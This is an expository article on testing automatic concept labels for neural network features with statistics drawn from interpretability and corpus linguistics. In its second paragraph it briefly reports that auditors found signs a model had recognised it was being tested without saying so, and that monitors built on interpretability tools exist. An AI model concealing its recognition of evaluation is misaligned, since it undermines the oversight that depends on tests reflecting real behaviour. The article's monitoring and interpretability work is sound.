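# Statistical Validity of Automatic Concept Labels for Neural Network Features

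## What does an automatic label claim about a feature?

Automatic concept labelling is a technique in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. A program takes one small part of a network at a time, collects inputs that activate it, and attaches a short description such as "plural nouns" or "legal clauses". Networks have far more parts than people can inspect by hand. GPT-2 XL, a small language model by present standards, has 307,200 neurons, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) extended the technique to millions of learned features. Each label is a statistical claim that can be false even when it sounds plausible, because the program chooses it from many possible descriptions using a finite sample of text or images.

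Developers now use tools developed from these labels in safety work. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the AI company Anthropic runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, although its interpretability team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. One such tool, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, helped auditors find signs that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised it was being tested without saying so.

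### Neurons, features and activations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers that successive layers transform. In a transformer, the usual design for such models, part of each layer multiplies that list by a matrix of learned weights and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each resulting number. Each output is one neuron's activation on the token. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, count a neuron as firing when its activation is positive, but other researchers set the threshold much higher. In an image network, the corresponding unit is usually a channel, which has one activation for each region of the image.

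Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. The usual explanation is that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over a combination of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network meant to separate these concepts. Its encoder turns a layer's activations h into a longer list z in which nearly every entry is zero. Each entry of z is an SAE feature. The decoder then rebuilds the activations as ĥ = b + Dz, where b is a constant and each column of the matrix D is a direction in activation space. Training commonly minimises the squared difference between h and ĥ plus a penalty that keeps z sparse. This objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, as Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. Showing that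 an entry of z matches anything a person would name requires separate evidence.

Researchers still label neurons. The blogger testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, summarises recent work by the company Goodfire, which argues that most neurons fire in only one kind of context and that written descriptions predict their firing. The kind of object a label describes matters little for the statistics. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, define a unit as any scalar function of the network's input, which covers neurons, directions in activation space and SAE entries. "Feature" can refer to any of these.

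### Choosing a label from a list

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated labelling for image networks. The researchers assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, they set a threshold that its activations exceed at 0.5% of all image locations, and used the locations above the threshold as the unit's mask. They compared this mask with each concept's mask by intersection over union (IoU), the area covered by both masks divided by the area covered by at least one. A unit counted as a detector if its IoU with some concept exceeded 0.04, and the concept with the highest IoU became its label.

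An overlap of 4% is a lenient standard. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but left the ranking of networks stable. They also had human raters check the labels in one network. Among the units that people could interpret, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer and 37% in the first, where Broden had too few words for simple colours and textures. A unit that responds to something missing from Broden's list of concepts cannot get a correct label.

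*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) removed the need for labelled images. The method uses CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, to score how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each probing image. It also records the feature's activation on the same images, then picks the word whose scores best match the activations under a chosen similarity function. The word list can be any length, but it still affects the result. Oikarinen and Weng tested the method on the output neurons of an image classifier, where the correct labels are the class names. The average similarity between the assigned and correct labels was 0.42 with Broden's vocabulary, 0.53 with the 20,000 words, and 0.97 with only the class names.

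### Having a language model write the label

In language research, written descriptions have largely replaced the fixed list. The approach goes back to *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), in which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues gave GPT-4 excerpts that strongly activated a GPT-2 neuron, with the activation beside each token, and had it write a short explanation. Most later pipelines follow this outline. In July 2024, the open-source research group EleutherAI simplified the prompt by marking the activating words and leaving out most of the activation values. If the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", the explainer (the model that writes the label) has a fair chance of producing the label "idioms". EleutherAI put the cost of labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features at $1,300 with an open model, compared with roughly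 $200,000 for earlier methods.

The explainer receives very little of the data, and the choice of excerpts affects the label. *Group-SAE* (2024) recorded activations over 10 million tokens but showed the explainer only 20 excerpts of 32 tokens per feature, ten on which the feature fired and ten chosen at random. EleutherAI found that explainers given only the strongest activations wrote narrow labels that fitted weaker activations badly, and that samples from the whole range of activations gave better labels. Some pipelines don't assume that each neuron represents one concept. *NeuronScope* (2026), for instance, uses several cooperating language-model agents to describe neurons that respond to more than one thing.

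A second language model, called the judge, usually scores each written label. In simulation, the method of Bills and colleagues, the judge reads the label and a text and predicts the activation at each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. In its announcement of the work, OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had labels scoring at least 0.8, and acknowledged that the vast majority of labels scored poorly.

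Simulation takes a lot of compute, and two tests that need less have become common. In detection, the judge reads whole excerpts and identifies those in which the feature fires. EleutherAI drew five excerpts from each tenth of the feature's activation range, fifty in all, and added twenty random excerpts in which the feature did not fire. Fuzzing tests individual tokens. The judge reads excerpts with some words marked and decides whether those are the words that activate the feature. For this test, EleutherAI used seventy activating excerpts and marked the wrong words in twenty of them. A judge that passes detection by recognising the general topic of a text may still fail fuzzing.

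Typical results are moderate. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median accuracies of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, and treats them as a sign that most of the labels are faithful. At that accuracy, the judge still gets about one decision in four wrong when given the label, compared with one in two for guessing on an evenly split set.

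### The general form of the claim

One formula covers these procedures. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat a concept as a function c(x) that gives the probability that the concept is present in input x. The label is then

ĉ = arg max sim(f, c; D), over all c in C,

where f is the feature, C the candidate set, D the probing corpus on which someone recorded the activations, and sim a measure of agreement such as IoU, correlation or accuracy. In words, the label is the candidate that agrees best with the feature on the inputs that were to hand. What a user of the label wants to know is sim(f, c) over all the inputs the network might meet, and D provides only an estimate of it. Written labels fit the formula loosely. Their candidate set is every sentence the explainer could have produced, so nobody can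 count it, and the explainer guesses at the maximum without computing it.

The formula also relates a feature only to inputs and leaves out its effect on the model's output. EleutherAI found a feature that fired on function words and punctuation in no evident pattern, yet raised the probability that the next word would be "she" or "her". An accurate label for the feature's inputs would omit this more interesting effect on the output.

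When a feature either fires or does not, and a concept is either present or absent, a two-by-two table can hold all the evidence about the pair from the probing corpus. The counts here are invented to illustrate this for a feature labeled "plural nouns" and a corpus of 10,000 tokens.

| | Plural noun | Not a plural noun | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Feature does not fire | 400 | 9,100 | 9,500 |
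| Total | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |

Recall is the number of tokens on which the feature fires and the label applies, divided by the number on which the feature fires, here 400 of 500, or 0.8. Precision is the same 400 divided by the 800 tokens to which the label applies, which gives 0.5. The IoU is 400 divided by the 900 tokens on which the feature fires or the label applies, which gives 0.44. So this feature fires mostly on plural nouns but on only half of them, and a better label might name a particular kind of plural noun.

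Oikarinen and colleagues use six pictures to show why neither precision nor recall is enough alone. In their example, a feature fires on two dogs and a cat but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. The label "animal" has perfect recall but a precision of 0.5, and the label "dog" has perfect precision but a recall of 0.67. Only "pet" is perfect on both. Yan and colleagues use the two terms the other way round because they treat the feature as a detector of the concept, whereas Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as a predictor of the feature.

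### Testing the claim

A feature and a concept will overlap somewhat by chance. Statisticians account for this by stating a null hypothesis, which here is a precise version of the claim that the feature and the concept are unrelated. For the table above, the simplest null hypothesis is that the feature fires on plural nouns at the same rate as on other tokens. Since 8% of all tokens are plural nouns, we would then expect about 40 of the 500 firing tokens to be plural nouns, but the table has 400.

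The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. For example, suppose five of 20 firing tokens are plural nouns. Under the null hypothesis, the expected number is 1.6, and five or more would occur about 1.8% of the time, so the p-value is 0.018. This is not the probability that the label is false, which would also depend on how plausible the label was beforehand and on how the researcher came to test it.

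A label can have a small p-value and still be nearly useless. If 70 of the 500 firing tokens were plural nouns instead of 400, the p-value would still be far below 0.001, because 70 is well above the 40 expected by chance, but "plural nouns" would not describe 86% of the firings. We therefore also need an effect size to measure how strong the association is, such as recall, precision, or the ratio of observed to expected overlap. That ratio is 10 in the table and 1.75 in the weaker case.

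A confidence interval shows how precisely a sample estimates a score such as recall. The method used to calculate it produces a range that contains the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, conventionally 95%. For a recall of 400 out of 500, the interval runs from about 0.76 to 0.83. For 8 out of 10, the same recall, it runs from about 0.49 to 0.94. Both calculations treat the tokens as independent draws, but neighbouring words in a document are not independent, so intervals that account for this are wider.

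### How a label can be wrong

P-values and confidence intervals directly address error due to chance in the sample. If ten excerpts all mention football, the feature may respond to football, or it may respond to past-tense verbs and the sample happened to over-represent match reports. More data from the same source reduces this error.

Selection is harder to see, because the final label doesn't show which candidates were rejected. A p-value of 0.018 applies to one concept that the researcher chose in advance. If the program had searched 1,000 unrelated concepts, each as common as plural nouns, about 18 would have scored as well by chance, and a procedure that picks the highest score would return one of them if no better concept was on the list. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore recommend scoring a label on data that wasn't used to produce it. Lamsiyah and colleagues, who call a feature description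 "a hypothesis about its behavior", likewise rank a label based only on selected activating examples as weak evidence. They rank it higher if it predicts activation on unseen examples, both positive and negative, and higher still if it also holds for near misses chosen to make it fail.

An association can also be real, large and repeatable without the network having learned anything. Text has structure before any network processes it, so a feature with random weights may still respond reliably to a few tokens that an explainer can describe reasonably well. In several settings of one comparison in Lamsiyah and colleagues' survey, networks with randomised weights received aggregate interpretability scores similar to those of trained networks. Rejecting the null hypothesis that a feature fires equally often everywhere is therefore not enough to credit its label to training.

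The probing corpus can also make a label misleading. Yan and colleagues give the example of a pneumonia-detection model with a neuron labeled "lung opacity" that actually responds to the markings a particular hospital puts on its chest X-rays. If that hospital also has sicker patients, the two explanations agree on nearly every image in the collection, and adding more images from the same source would not show which is correct. OpenAI likewise warned that its GPT-2 labels describe correlations, and that even labels with high scores may do very poorly on text unlike the text used to produce them.

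Finally, the language models that write and score the labels make mistakes. An explainer may miss the pattern or describe it too broadly. A judge may misread a good label or guess correctly from a vague one. Feldhus and Kopf observe that a high simulation score may reflect the simulator's skill at finding patterns more than the quality of the description. EleutherAI found that detection and fuzzing scores changed with the size of the judge while the labels stayed the same. A low score can therefore result from a wrong label, a feature that no short phrase describes, or a judge that is not capable enough.

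## How does corpus linguistics test whether a word is characteristic of a text?

Corpus linguists study language by counting words in large collections of text. They routinely look for words that distinguish one collection, the target corpus, from another, the reference corpus. A word's keyness is the degree to which it is more frequent in the target corpus than in the reference corpus. If the target is academic articles and the reference is fiction, verbs such as "derive" and "hypothesize" have high keyness. With a different reference corpus, different words would have high keyness.

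The same comparison can provide evidence for a feature's label. The tokens on which the feature fires become the target corpus, and all other tokens become the reference corpus. If "hereby", "pursuant" and "whereas" have high keyness, "legal clauses" is a reasonable label. An explainer typically reads a few dozen excerpts, whereas this comparison uses every token in the probing corpus. But the comparison yields only a list of words, and a person or model still has to name what they have in common.

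Sometimes the most informative word is near the firing token. For example, if a feature fires on the full stop after a legal citation, its target corpus would contain only full stops. The analyst can instead count the words in a window around each firing token. In a model that reads from left to right, an activation depends only on the current token and earlier ones, so the window should extend backwards from the firing token. Wide windows bring in irrelevant words. Windows also overlap when the feature fires on neighbouring tokens, so the analyst has to merge them to avoid counting a word twice.

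### The log-likelihood statistic

Suppose a feature fires on 10,000 of the 1,000,000 tokens in a probing corpus. Word A accounts for 60 of these 10,000 tokens and 1,940 of the rest. (All counts for this feature are invented.) Word A makes up 0.2% of the corpus, so if the feature were unrelated to it, we would expect it about 20 times among the tokens the feature fires on. The table shows expected counts in brackets.

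| | Word A | Other words | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 60 (20) | 9,940 (9,980) | 10,000 |
| Feature does not fire | 1,940 (1,980) | 988,060 (988,020) | 990,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |

The usual test statistic for such a table is the log-likelihood statistic, G². Dunning (1993), in *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence*, derived it for text by treating each token as the toss of a biased coin that comes up "word A" with probability p. If k of n tokens are word A, the likelihood of p is proportional to

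L(p; k, n) = p^k (1 − p)^(n − k).

Under the null hypothesis, firing tokens and other tokens share a single rate. The value that fits best is the overall rate, p = 2,000/1,000,000 = 0.002. If the two groups can have different rates, the best values are the observed ones, p₁ = 60/10,000 = 0.006 and p₂ = 1,940/990,000 = 0.00196. The likelihood ratio λ compares the two fits:

λ = L(p; k₁, n₁) L(p; k₂, n₂) / [L(p₁; k₁, n₁) L(p₂; k₂, n₂)],

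and G² is −2 ln λ. Taking logarithms turns the products into a sum with one term for each cell of the table. The top left cell contributes k₁ ln(p₁/p), which is 60 ln(60/20), the observed count times the logarithm of observed over expected. The other cells have the same form, so

G² = 2 Σ O ln(O/E),

where O is a cell's observed count and E its expected count. For word A the four terms are 65.9, −39.6, −39.9 and 40.0. They add up to 26.4, so G² is 52.8. Put another way, the counts are about 290 billion times as probable with two separate rates as with one.

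If the null hypothesis holds and the tokens are independent, G² approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, because the alternative hypothesis has one more rate to fit than the null. A value above 3.84 then occurs about 5% of the time, and a value of 52.8 or higher occurs less than once in a trillion times.

Pearson's older and better-known chi-squared test compares the sum of (O − E)²/E with the same distribution. For word A that sum is 81.0, well above G². Pearson's test uses a normal curve to approximate the coin-tossing probabilities, which works poorly for rare words and extreme results. Dunning found that the two statistics diverged sharply when the target was much smaller than the reference and the word was over-represented in the target. Features that rarely fire produce tables of this kind.

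Pearson's statistic and G² can differ widely for a word that occurs only once in the corpus. If that occurrence is on a firing token, Pearson's statistic is 99, higher than for word A, but G² is only 9.2. Dunning saw the same effect when looking for pairs of words that occur together unusually often in 31,777 words of text from a Swiss bank. Pairs that occurred only once, such as the misspelled "sees posibilities", dominated the top of the chi-squared ranking. The G² ranking began with "the swiss", "can be" and "previous year". Of the 2,693 pairs, 2,682 were too rare for the chi-squared test to be valid.

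G² is also an approximation. If a word occurs only once, the chance that it falls on a firing token is 10,000 in 1,000,000, or 0.01, but the resulting G² of 9.2 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.002. Fisher's exact test avoids this error by computing the probability directly from all the ways of dividing the tokens. Dunning suggested that it might work better than G², and Moore, in *On Log-Likelihood-Ratios and the Significance of Rare Events*, later compared the two on associations between words in different languages. For labels, the simplest precaution is to use the exact test whenever the expected count is small.

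### Significance and effect size

The word "the" makes up 6% of the same corpus, so we would expect it 600 times among the 10,000 firing tokens. It occurs 700 times, which gives a G² of 17.1 and a p-value of about 0.00004. As with the weaker "plural nouns" example earlier, the result is significant but the label is useless, because 93% of the firings are on other words.

Corpus linguists often measure such a difference by the log ratio, the base-2 logarithm of the word's relative frequency in the target divided by that in the reference. Each additional unit doubles the frequency ratio. Word A is 3.06 times as frequent among firing tokens as elsewhere, a log ratio of 1.61. "The" is 1.17 times as frequent, a log ratio of 0.22. Search engines instead give less weight to words like "the" that occur in many documents.

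G² grows in proportion to the amount of text if the rates stay the same. In a corpus ten times as large, "the" would have a G² of 171, more than three times the value for word A in the smaller corpus, but its log ratio would still be 0.22. Two features that fire at different rates therefore can't be compared by the G² of their best words, because the one that fires more often has more data.

The log ratio has the opposite weakness. A word that occurs only once, on a firing token, has an infinite log ratio. Mildenberger (2023), in *Assessing Keyness using Permutation Tests*, suggests adding a small number, such as one, to the word's count and the total in both corpora. This makes the log ratio finite, but with corpora that differ in size as much as these do, it is still 7.6, far above word A's. In general, Mildenberger advises filtering words by significance and then ranking the remaining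 words by effect size. Researchers seldom do this. About 80% of the 47 keyness studies reviewed by Sönning (2023) in *Evaluation of keyness metrics* used the log-likelihood test to rank words.

### Why tokens are not independent draws

The p-values so far treat tokens as independent, but a name that appears once in a document will probably appear there again, and it may never appear in a document on another subject.

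Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues (2016), in *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora*, give an example from the British National Corpus, which contains about 100 million words. In its prose fiction, male authors use the name "Matilda" 408 times and female authors 169 times. Both G² and chi-squared give p-values below 0.0001 for this difference. But only five of the 409 texts contain the name, and all 408 of the men's uses come from one text. Three tests that treat each text as one observation give p-values of 0.19, 0.44 and 0.78.

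The counts of common words also vary more between texts than they would if words were independent draws. Kilgarriff (2005), in *Language is never, ever, ever, random*, randomly divided 820 long texts from the written part of the corpus into two halves, so any differences between the halves were due to chance. If words behaved like independent draws, each word would contribute 0.5 to the chi-squared statistic on average. The average was 18.76 for the ten most frequent words and 1.15 even for the rarest group.

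Lijffijt and colleagues measured how badly each test performs in this situation. In each of 500 repetitions, they drew two random groups of 200 fiction texts, kept the first 2,000 words of each text, and tested 3,302 words for a difference between the groups. The groups differed only by chance, so a sound test should give a p-value below 0.1 in about 10% of the repetitions, below 0.01 in about 1%, and so on. The p-values departed detectably from this pattern for 65% of words with G² and 57.6% with chi-squared. With the three tests that treat texts as the observations, they did so for between 3.6% and 4.8% of words, all of them infrequent and unevenly spread. When the researchers shuffled individual words instead of whole texts, G² no longer produced too many small p-values for frequent words, which shows that the problem in the first experiment came from the way words cluster in texts.

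Survey statisticians use a rough correction for clustered data, the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here m is the number of observations in each cluster and ρ is the intra-cluster correlation, which is 0 if observations from the same cluster are no more alike than any others and 1 if they are identical. Suppose our feature fires on 20 tokens in each of 500 documents, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the 10,000 firing tokens carry about as much information as 3,450 independent ones. Dividing G² by 2.9 lowers it from 52.8 to 18.2 for word A and from 17.1 to 5.9 for "the".

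Word A remains clearly significant after that correction, but ρ is not the same for every word. If word A is a character's name, its ρ might be 0.5, which gives a design effect of 10.5 and a corrected G² of 5.0. "The" is spread much more evenly. With a ρ of 0.01, its corrected G² would be 14.3, and it would rank above word A. For this reason, as Mildenberger points out, requiring a higher G² for every word does not solve the problem.

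### Shuffling whole documents

Mildenberger's solution is a permutation test, which estimates how a score would vary by chance by reshuffling the actual documents. It works as follows:

1. For every document, record how often the word occurs and how many tokens the document contains.
2. Compute the keyness score for the real target and reference corpora. Any score will do, including G² and the log ratio.
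3. Shuffle the documents and deal them out again, keeping the number of documents in each corpus the same.
4. Compute the score for the shuffled corpora.
5. Repeat the shuffling many times. The p-value is the number of shuffles that scored at least as high as the real corpora, plus one, divided by the total number of shuffles, plus one.

The shuffles keep each document intact, so the shuffled scores reflect the clustering in the real text. A name that occurs 408 times in one document will produce a huge score in every shuffle, on one side or the other, so its real score will no longer look unusual. Adding one to both counts keeps the p-value above zero.

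Mildenberger compared 919 transcripts of Irish parliamentary debates from 2001–2010 with 925 from the preceding decade. According to the standard G² test, about 40% of the 193,170 distinct words differed in frequency at the 5% level. But far more than 5% of words also came out as significant in most of 100 random divisions of the same transcripts, where any difference was due to chance. The permutation test usually kept false positives near the intended level. In a smaller comparison of news stories about company acquisitions with stories about crude oil, the permutation test raised the p-value for "acquire" from 0.0003 to 0.005.

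The procedure needs a lot of computation. With 10,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0001, which is too large when an analyst corrects for testing thousands of words. Mildenberger recommends millions of shuffles, but only for words that look promising after a first run of a few thousand. Even so, running a million shuffles for each of the 1.5 million GPT-2 features for which EleutherAI estimated costs would take 1.5 trillion shuffles.

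Mildenberger's test assigns each document entirely to the target or the reference. This works for ordinary keyness studies, but a neural network feature may fire on only some of a document's tokens. One solution is to take a single excerpt from each document, choosing some where the feature fires and some where it does not, and shuffle the excerpts. Excerpts of equal length would also satisfy the test's assumption that target documents are not systematically longer than reference documents.

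Another way is to take two excerpts from each document, one where the feature fires and one where it does not, and randomly swap them within each pair. This resembles Mildenberger's proposed extension for mixed corpora, which shuffles tweets and newspaper articles separately. Pairing removes differences between documents, so it suits a feature that responds to particular words or grammatical forms. It would be a poor test of a football feature, because both excerpts from a match report would be about football.

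### Counting documents as well as words

A permutation test can show that a word's high score depends on a few documents, but a word with a statistically significant score may still be missing from most documents in the target corpus. Corpus linguists therefore also measure dispersion, which is how evenly a word's occurrences are spread across documents.

Jesse Egbert and Douglas Biber proposed the simplest measure, text dispersion, which is the share of documents that contain the word at least once. If word A's 60 occurrences among the firing tokens come from 60 of the 500 documents, its text dispersion in the target is 0.12. If all 60 come from four documents, it is 0.008, although G² and the log ratio are the same in both cases. To measure keyness, the analyst also calculates text dispersion in the reference corpus and takes the difference or ratio of the two values.

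Sönning shows how the methods differ using two invented corpora, each with ten texts of 2,000 words. One word occurs 130 times in the target corpus and 22 times in the reference corpus. It appears in eight target texts and five reference texts, so its text dispersion, the share of texts that contain it, is 0.8 in the target and 0.5 in the reference. The ordinary G² test, which treats each corpus as a sample of 20,000 words, gives a p-value below 10⁻¹⁵. A likelihood-ratio test on the number of texts that contain the word gives a p-value of 0.155. The Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which ranks all the texts by how often the word occurs in them and compares the ranks in the two corpora, gives 0.022.

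Text dispersion ignores repetition within a document, and longer documents are more likely to contain any given word. In excerpts as short as 32 tokens, a content word seldom occurs twice in the same excerpt, so counting excerpts is almost the same as counting occurrences. Tests of feature labels should count the source documents rather than the excerpts themselves.

Other measures use the full distribution. Stefan Gries, a corpus linguist who has developed several of them, defines one called deviation of proportions as

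DP = ½ Σ |sᵢ − vᵢ|,

where sᵢ is document i's share of all the words in the corpus and vᵢ is its share of the word's occurrences. DP is 0 when every document has its proportional share, and it approaches 1 when all the occurrences are in one small document. If the 500 documents are equally long in our example, DP is 0.99 when word A is in four documents and 0.88 when it is in 60. The second figure is still high because 60 occurrences cannot cover 500 documents, so it makes sense to compare DP only between words of similar frequency.

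Gries has also argued that keyness should combine frequency, association and dispersion. Frequency shows whether the word is common enough in the target to matter, and association shows how strongly it favours the target over the reference. For association he uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of proportions is from another. Three per cent of word A's occurrences are on firing tokens, which make up 1% of the corpus, so the divergence is

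0.03 ln(0.03/0.01) + 0.97 ln(0.97/0.99) = 0.013.

The word "the" has 1.17% of its occurrences on firing tokens and a divergence of 0.00013. Word A's divergence is about 100 times as large, but its G² is only three times as large. Unlike G², divergence does not increase with the size of the corpus. Dispersion is then a separate component, and the analyst has to decide how much weight to give frequency, association and dispersion. Frequency and dispersion matter more when a label is meant to cover most of a feature's firings, and association matters more when the label is meant to distinguish the feature from similar ones.

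### Which measures find the right words?

Sönning compared how well 32 keyness metrics find verbs typical of academic writing, a task with a known answer. The target was the academic section of the Corpus of Contemporary American English, and the reference was its fiction section. Each section contains about 140 million words in 26,000 texts. Sönning divided the two sections into 100 smaller corpora, each with about 260 academic and 260 fiction texts, as if 100 researchers had each collected their own sample.

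Sönning then used every metric to rank the same 700 verbs in each of the 100 corpora, and checked the rankings against an established list of academic vocabulary, which contained 223 of the 700 verbs. A metric's coverage is the share of those 223 verbs that appear in its top 223. Its reliability is the average correlation between its rankings in different corpora.

The Wilcoxon test had a median coverage of 0.75 and a reliability of 0.93. The simple difference in text dispersion scored 0.75 and 0.92, and G², the most popular keyness statistic, scored 0.48 and 0.81. A random ordering of the verbs would have an expected coverage of 223/700, or 0.32, so the coverage of G² was closer to chance than to the best metrics. The signed version of Gries's divergence, used without dispersion, had the lowest coverage among the measures of frequency difference, at 0.30.

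These results are not conclusive for feature labels. Sönning acknowledges that the reference list, which took account of both frequency and dispersion, may have favoured metrics that combine the two. The study also covered only verbs, in texts averaging about 5,000 words. Some findings weakened the case for text-level measures. The difference in overall word rates performed better when Sönning pooled all the words in a corpus than when he averaged the rates of individual texts, perhaps because averaging gives short texts, whose rates are erratic, as much weight as long ones. Still, the results give little support for ranking candidate labels by G² alone.

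### Is significance testing worth doing?

Some corpus linguists would give up significance tests altogether. Kilgarriff objects that nobody chooses words at random, so the null hypothesis is never exactly true and enough data will always refute it. His example is a test of whether supermarket customers who buy cat food are more or less likely to buy shoe polish. A thousand shopping trips would show no connection, but a billion probably would, because the two purchases are bound to be faintly linked through the weather, income or the day of the week. Rejecting the null hypothesis would then mainly reflect the size of the sample.

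He also cites researchers who wanted to learn which grammatical constructions each verb allows and had to filter out errors made by their software. Accepting constructions above a certain relative frequency worked better than using either of two significance tests.

Koplenig (2019), in *Against statistical significance testing in corpus linguistics*, reaches the same conclusion for a different reason. He argues that a significance test requires the researcher to choose the sample at random, but does not require speakers to choose their words at random. Corpus linguists don't sample at random, and they can't, because no one can list every utterance in English. A p-value calculated from a convenient collection of texts therefore has no clear meaning for the language as a whole. Using texts instead of words as the observations does not make the sample random.

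Defenders of testing reply that its critics blame the method for mistakes in how it is used. Lijffijt and colleagues agree with Kilgarriff that words are not independent, but see this as a reason to test at the level of texts. Kilgarriff's two halves came from the same population, so a sound test should have found few differences between them. In Lijffijt and colleagues' experiment, text-level tests did find few differences in such splits. Gries (2010), in *Help in Applying Appropriate Statistical Test and Its Interpretation*, a post to a mailing list, adds that p-values sometimes work exactly as they should once researchers correct them for the number of tests. He also challenges the rule of thumb that a difference counts only if one rate is at least twice the other. In our example, that rule would sensibly accept word A and reject "the", but it would also accept any word whose only occurrence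 happens to fall on a firing token.

Koplenig's argument is weaker for feature labels than for linguistics. He allows in a footnote that testing is legitimate when researchers draw a random sample from a large corpus and want to generalise to that corpus. Someone labelling features can do this by sampling documents at random from a model's training data or from a record of its use, though the conclusion then applies only to that collection. Kilgarriff's argument is still strong, because it is easy to record activations on millions of tokens, and with enough tokens almost any word will pass the test. A document-level test is useful for removing words whose high scores come from a handful of texts. Whether a remaining word belongs in the label depends on its effect size and dispersion.

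### A chi-squared filter for grammar neurons

None of the labelling pipelines described so far, from *Network Dissection* to EleutherAI's, includes a full keyness analysis, which combines a reference corpus, a document-level test, an effect size and a measure of dispersion. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler, 2025) does use one part of this analysis, a chi-squared test, to select neurons associated with grammar in the language model Llama-3-8B.

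They gave the model 4,800 unfinished sentences from the British National Corpus, each with a next word that was clearly a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. They used half of the sentences to find neurons. For each of these, they estimated how much every neuron contributed to the prediction and kept the top 5% in each layer. For each part of speech, they took the 100 neurons in each layer that had made the top 5% most often. Many neurons were on more than one of these lists, so this left 6,623 distinct candidates across the model.

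For each candidate neuron, the researchers counted how many times it had been among the top contributors for nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. They compared these four counts with the numbers expected from the mix of sentences and kept the neuron if the p-value was below 0.05. The sentences came from a very large pool, so clustering is probably a smaller problem here than in a corpus of whole documents. But the test was not very selective, since 5,228 of the 6,623 candidates (79%) passed. About 330 would have passed by chance even if none had any link to grammar. The true number of chance passes could be higher because the researchers chose the candidates using the same counts that they then tested, so a neuron that came up unusually often for adverbs by luck was more likely both to become a candidate and to pass.

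The study's better evidence comes from the other half of the sentences. Classifiers whose only input was which of a layer's selected neurons were among the top contributors predicted the next word's part of speech with an average accuracy of 84%, compared with about 42% for always guessing "noun". However, accuracy was similar without the chi-squared filter, so the filter's main benefit was a shorter list.

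The researchers also found that disabling the selected neurons changed the part of speech of the model's next word in 41.2% of cases on average. Disabling the same number of random neurons changed it in 3.6%. This comparison shows that the selected neurons matter to the model's output. It can't show that they are specific to grammar, because the researchers had selected them, unlike the random ones, for their large contributions. A fairer control would be neurons that contribute just as much but failed the chi-squared test. The study also reports no effect size for individual neurons, so a neuron that slightly favours verbs counts as a grammar neuron just as much as one that responds to almost nothing else.

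## How should words, features and labels be weighted by rarity?

Search engines usually give rarer words more weight and rank words or documents by the weighted counts, because words like "the" are frequent in a text without revealing anything about it. When candidate labels for a feature are ranked this way, some word always comes first, even if the feature responds to nothing in particular. A high rank is therefore a reason to consider a label but doesn't prove that it is right. The same kind of weighting can also give less weight to features that fire on almost every input and to labels that fit many features.

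### Inverse document frequency

Spärck Jones (1972), in *A statistical interpretation of term specificity and its application in retrieval*, proposed weighting terms by rarity in keyword search. She argued that the number of documents a term occurs in matters for retrieval, regardless of whether its meaning is specific, like "cocoa", or general, like "beverage". In one of her three test collections, the stem "flow" occurred in 144 of 200 documents, so a match on it did little to narrow a search.

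Deleting the most frequent terms made searches worse. About half the terms in people's requests were very frequent, and without them the largest share of relevant documents that a search could find fell from 75% to 25% in one collection. Keeping these terms but giving them less weight improved results in all three collections. A term's weight drops by one each time the number of documents containing it roughly doubles. In the 200-document collection, a term found in three documents has a weight of 7 and a term found in 90 has a weight of 2.

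The modern version is a smooth curve, the inverse document frequency (IDF). Multiplying it by the word's count in a document, its term frequency, gives TF-IDF:

TF-IDF(w, d) = tf(w, d) × ln(N/df(w)),

where tf(w, d) is the number of times word w occurs in document d, N is the number of documents and df(w) is the number that contain w. To find words for a label, an analyst can treat all the tokens on which the feature fires as one document and take df from the whole probing corpus.

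The document frequencies have to come from many documents. In *Fightin' Words*, Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) tried TF-IDF on only two documents, one combining Democrats' speeches about abortion in the US Senate in 1999–2000 and the other combining Republicans'. Any word that both parties used had an IDF of ln(2/2), which is zero, so only words that a single party used received any weight. The same would happen if an analyst treated the tokens on which a feature fires as one document and all other tokens as the other.

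Class-based TF-IDF avoids this problem. Grootendorst (2022), in *BERTopic*, developed it for a program that sorts documents into clusters by subject and lists the typical words of each cluster. The weight of word w in class c is

W(w, c) = tf(w, c) × ln(1 + A/tf(w)),

where tf(w) is the word's count in all classes together and A is the average number of words per class. In feature labelling, the tokens on which each feature fires could form a class.

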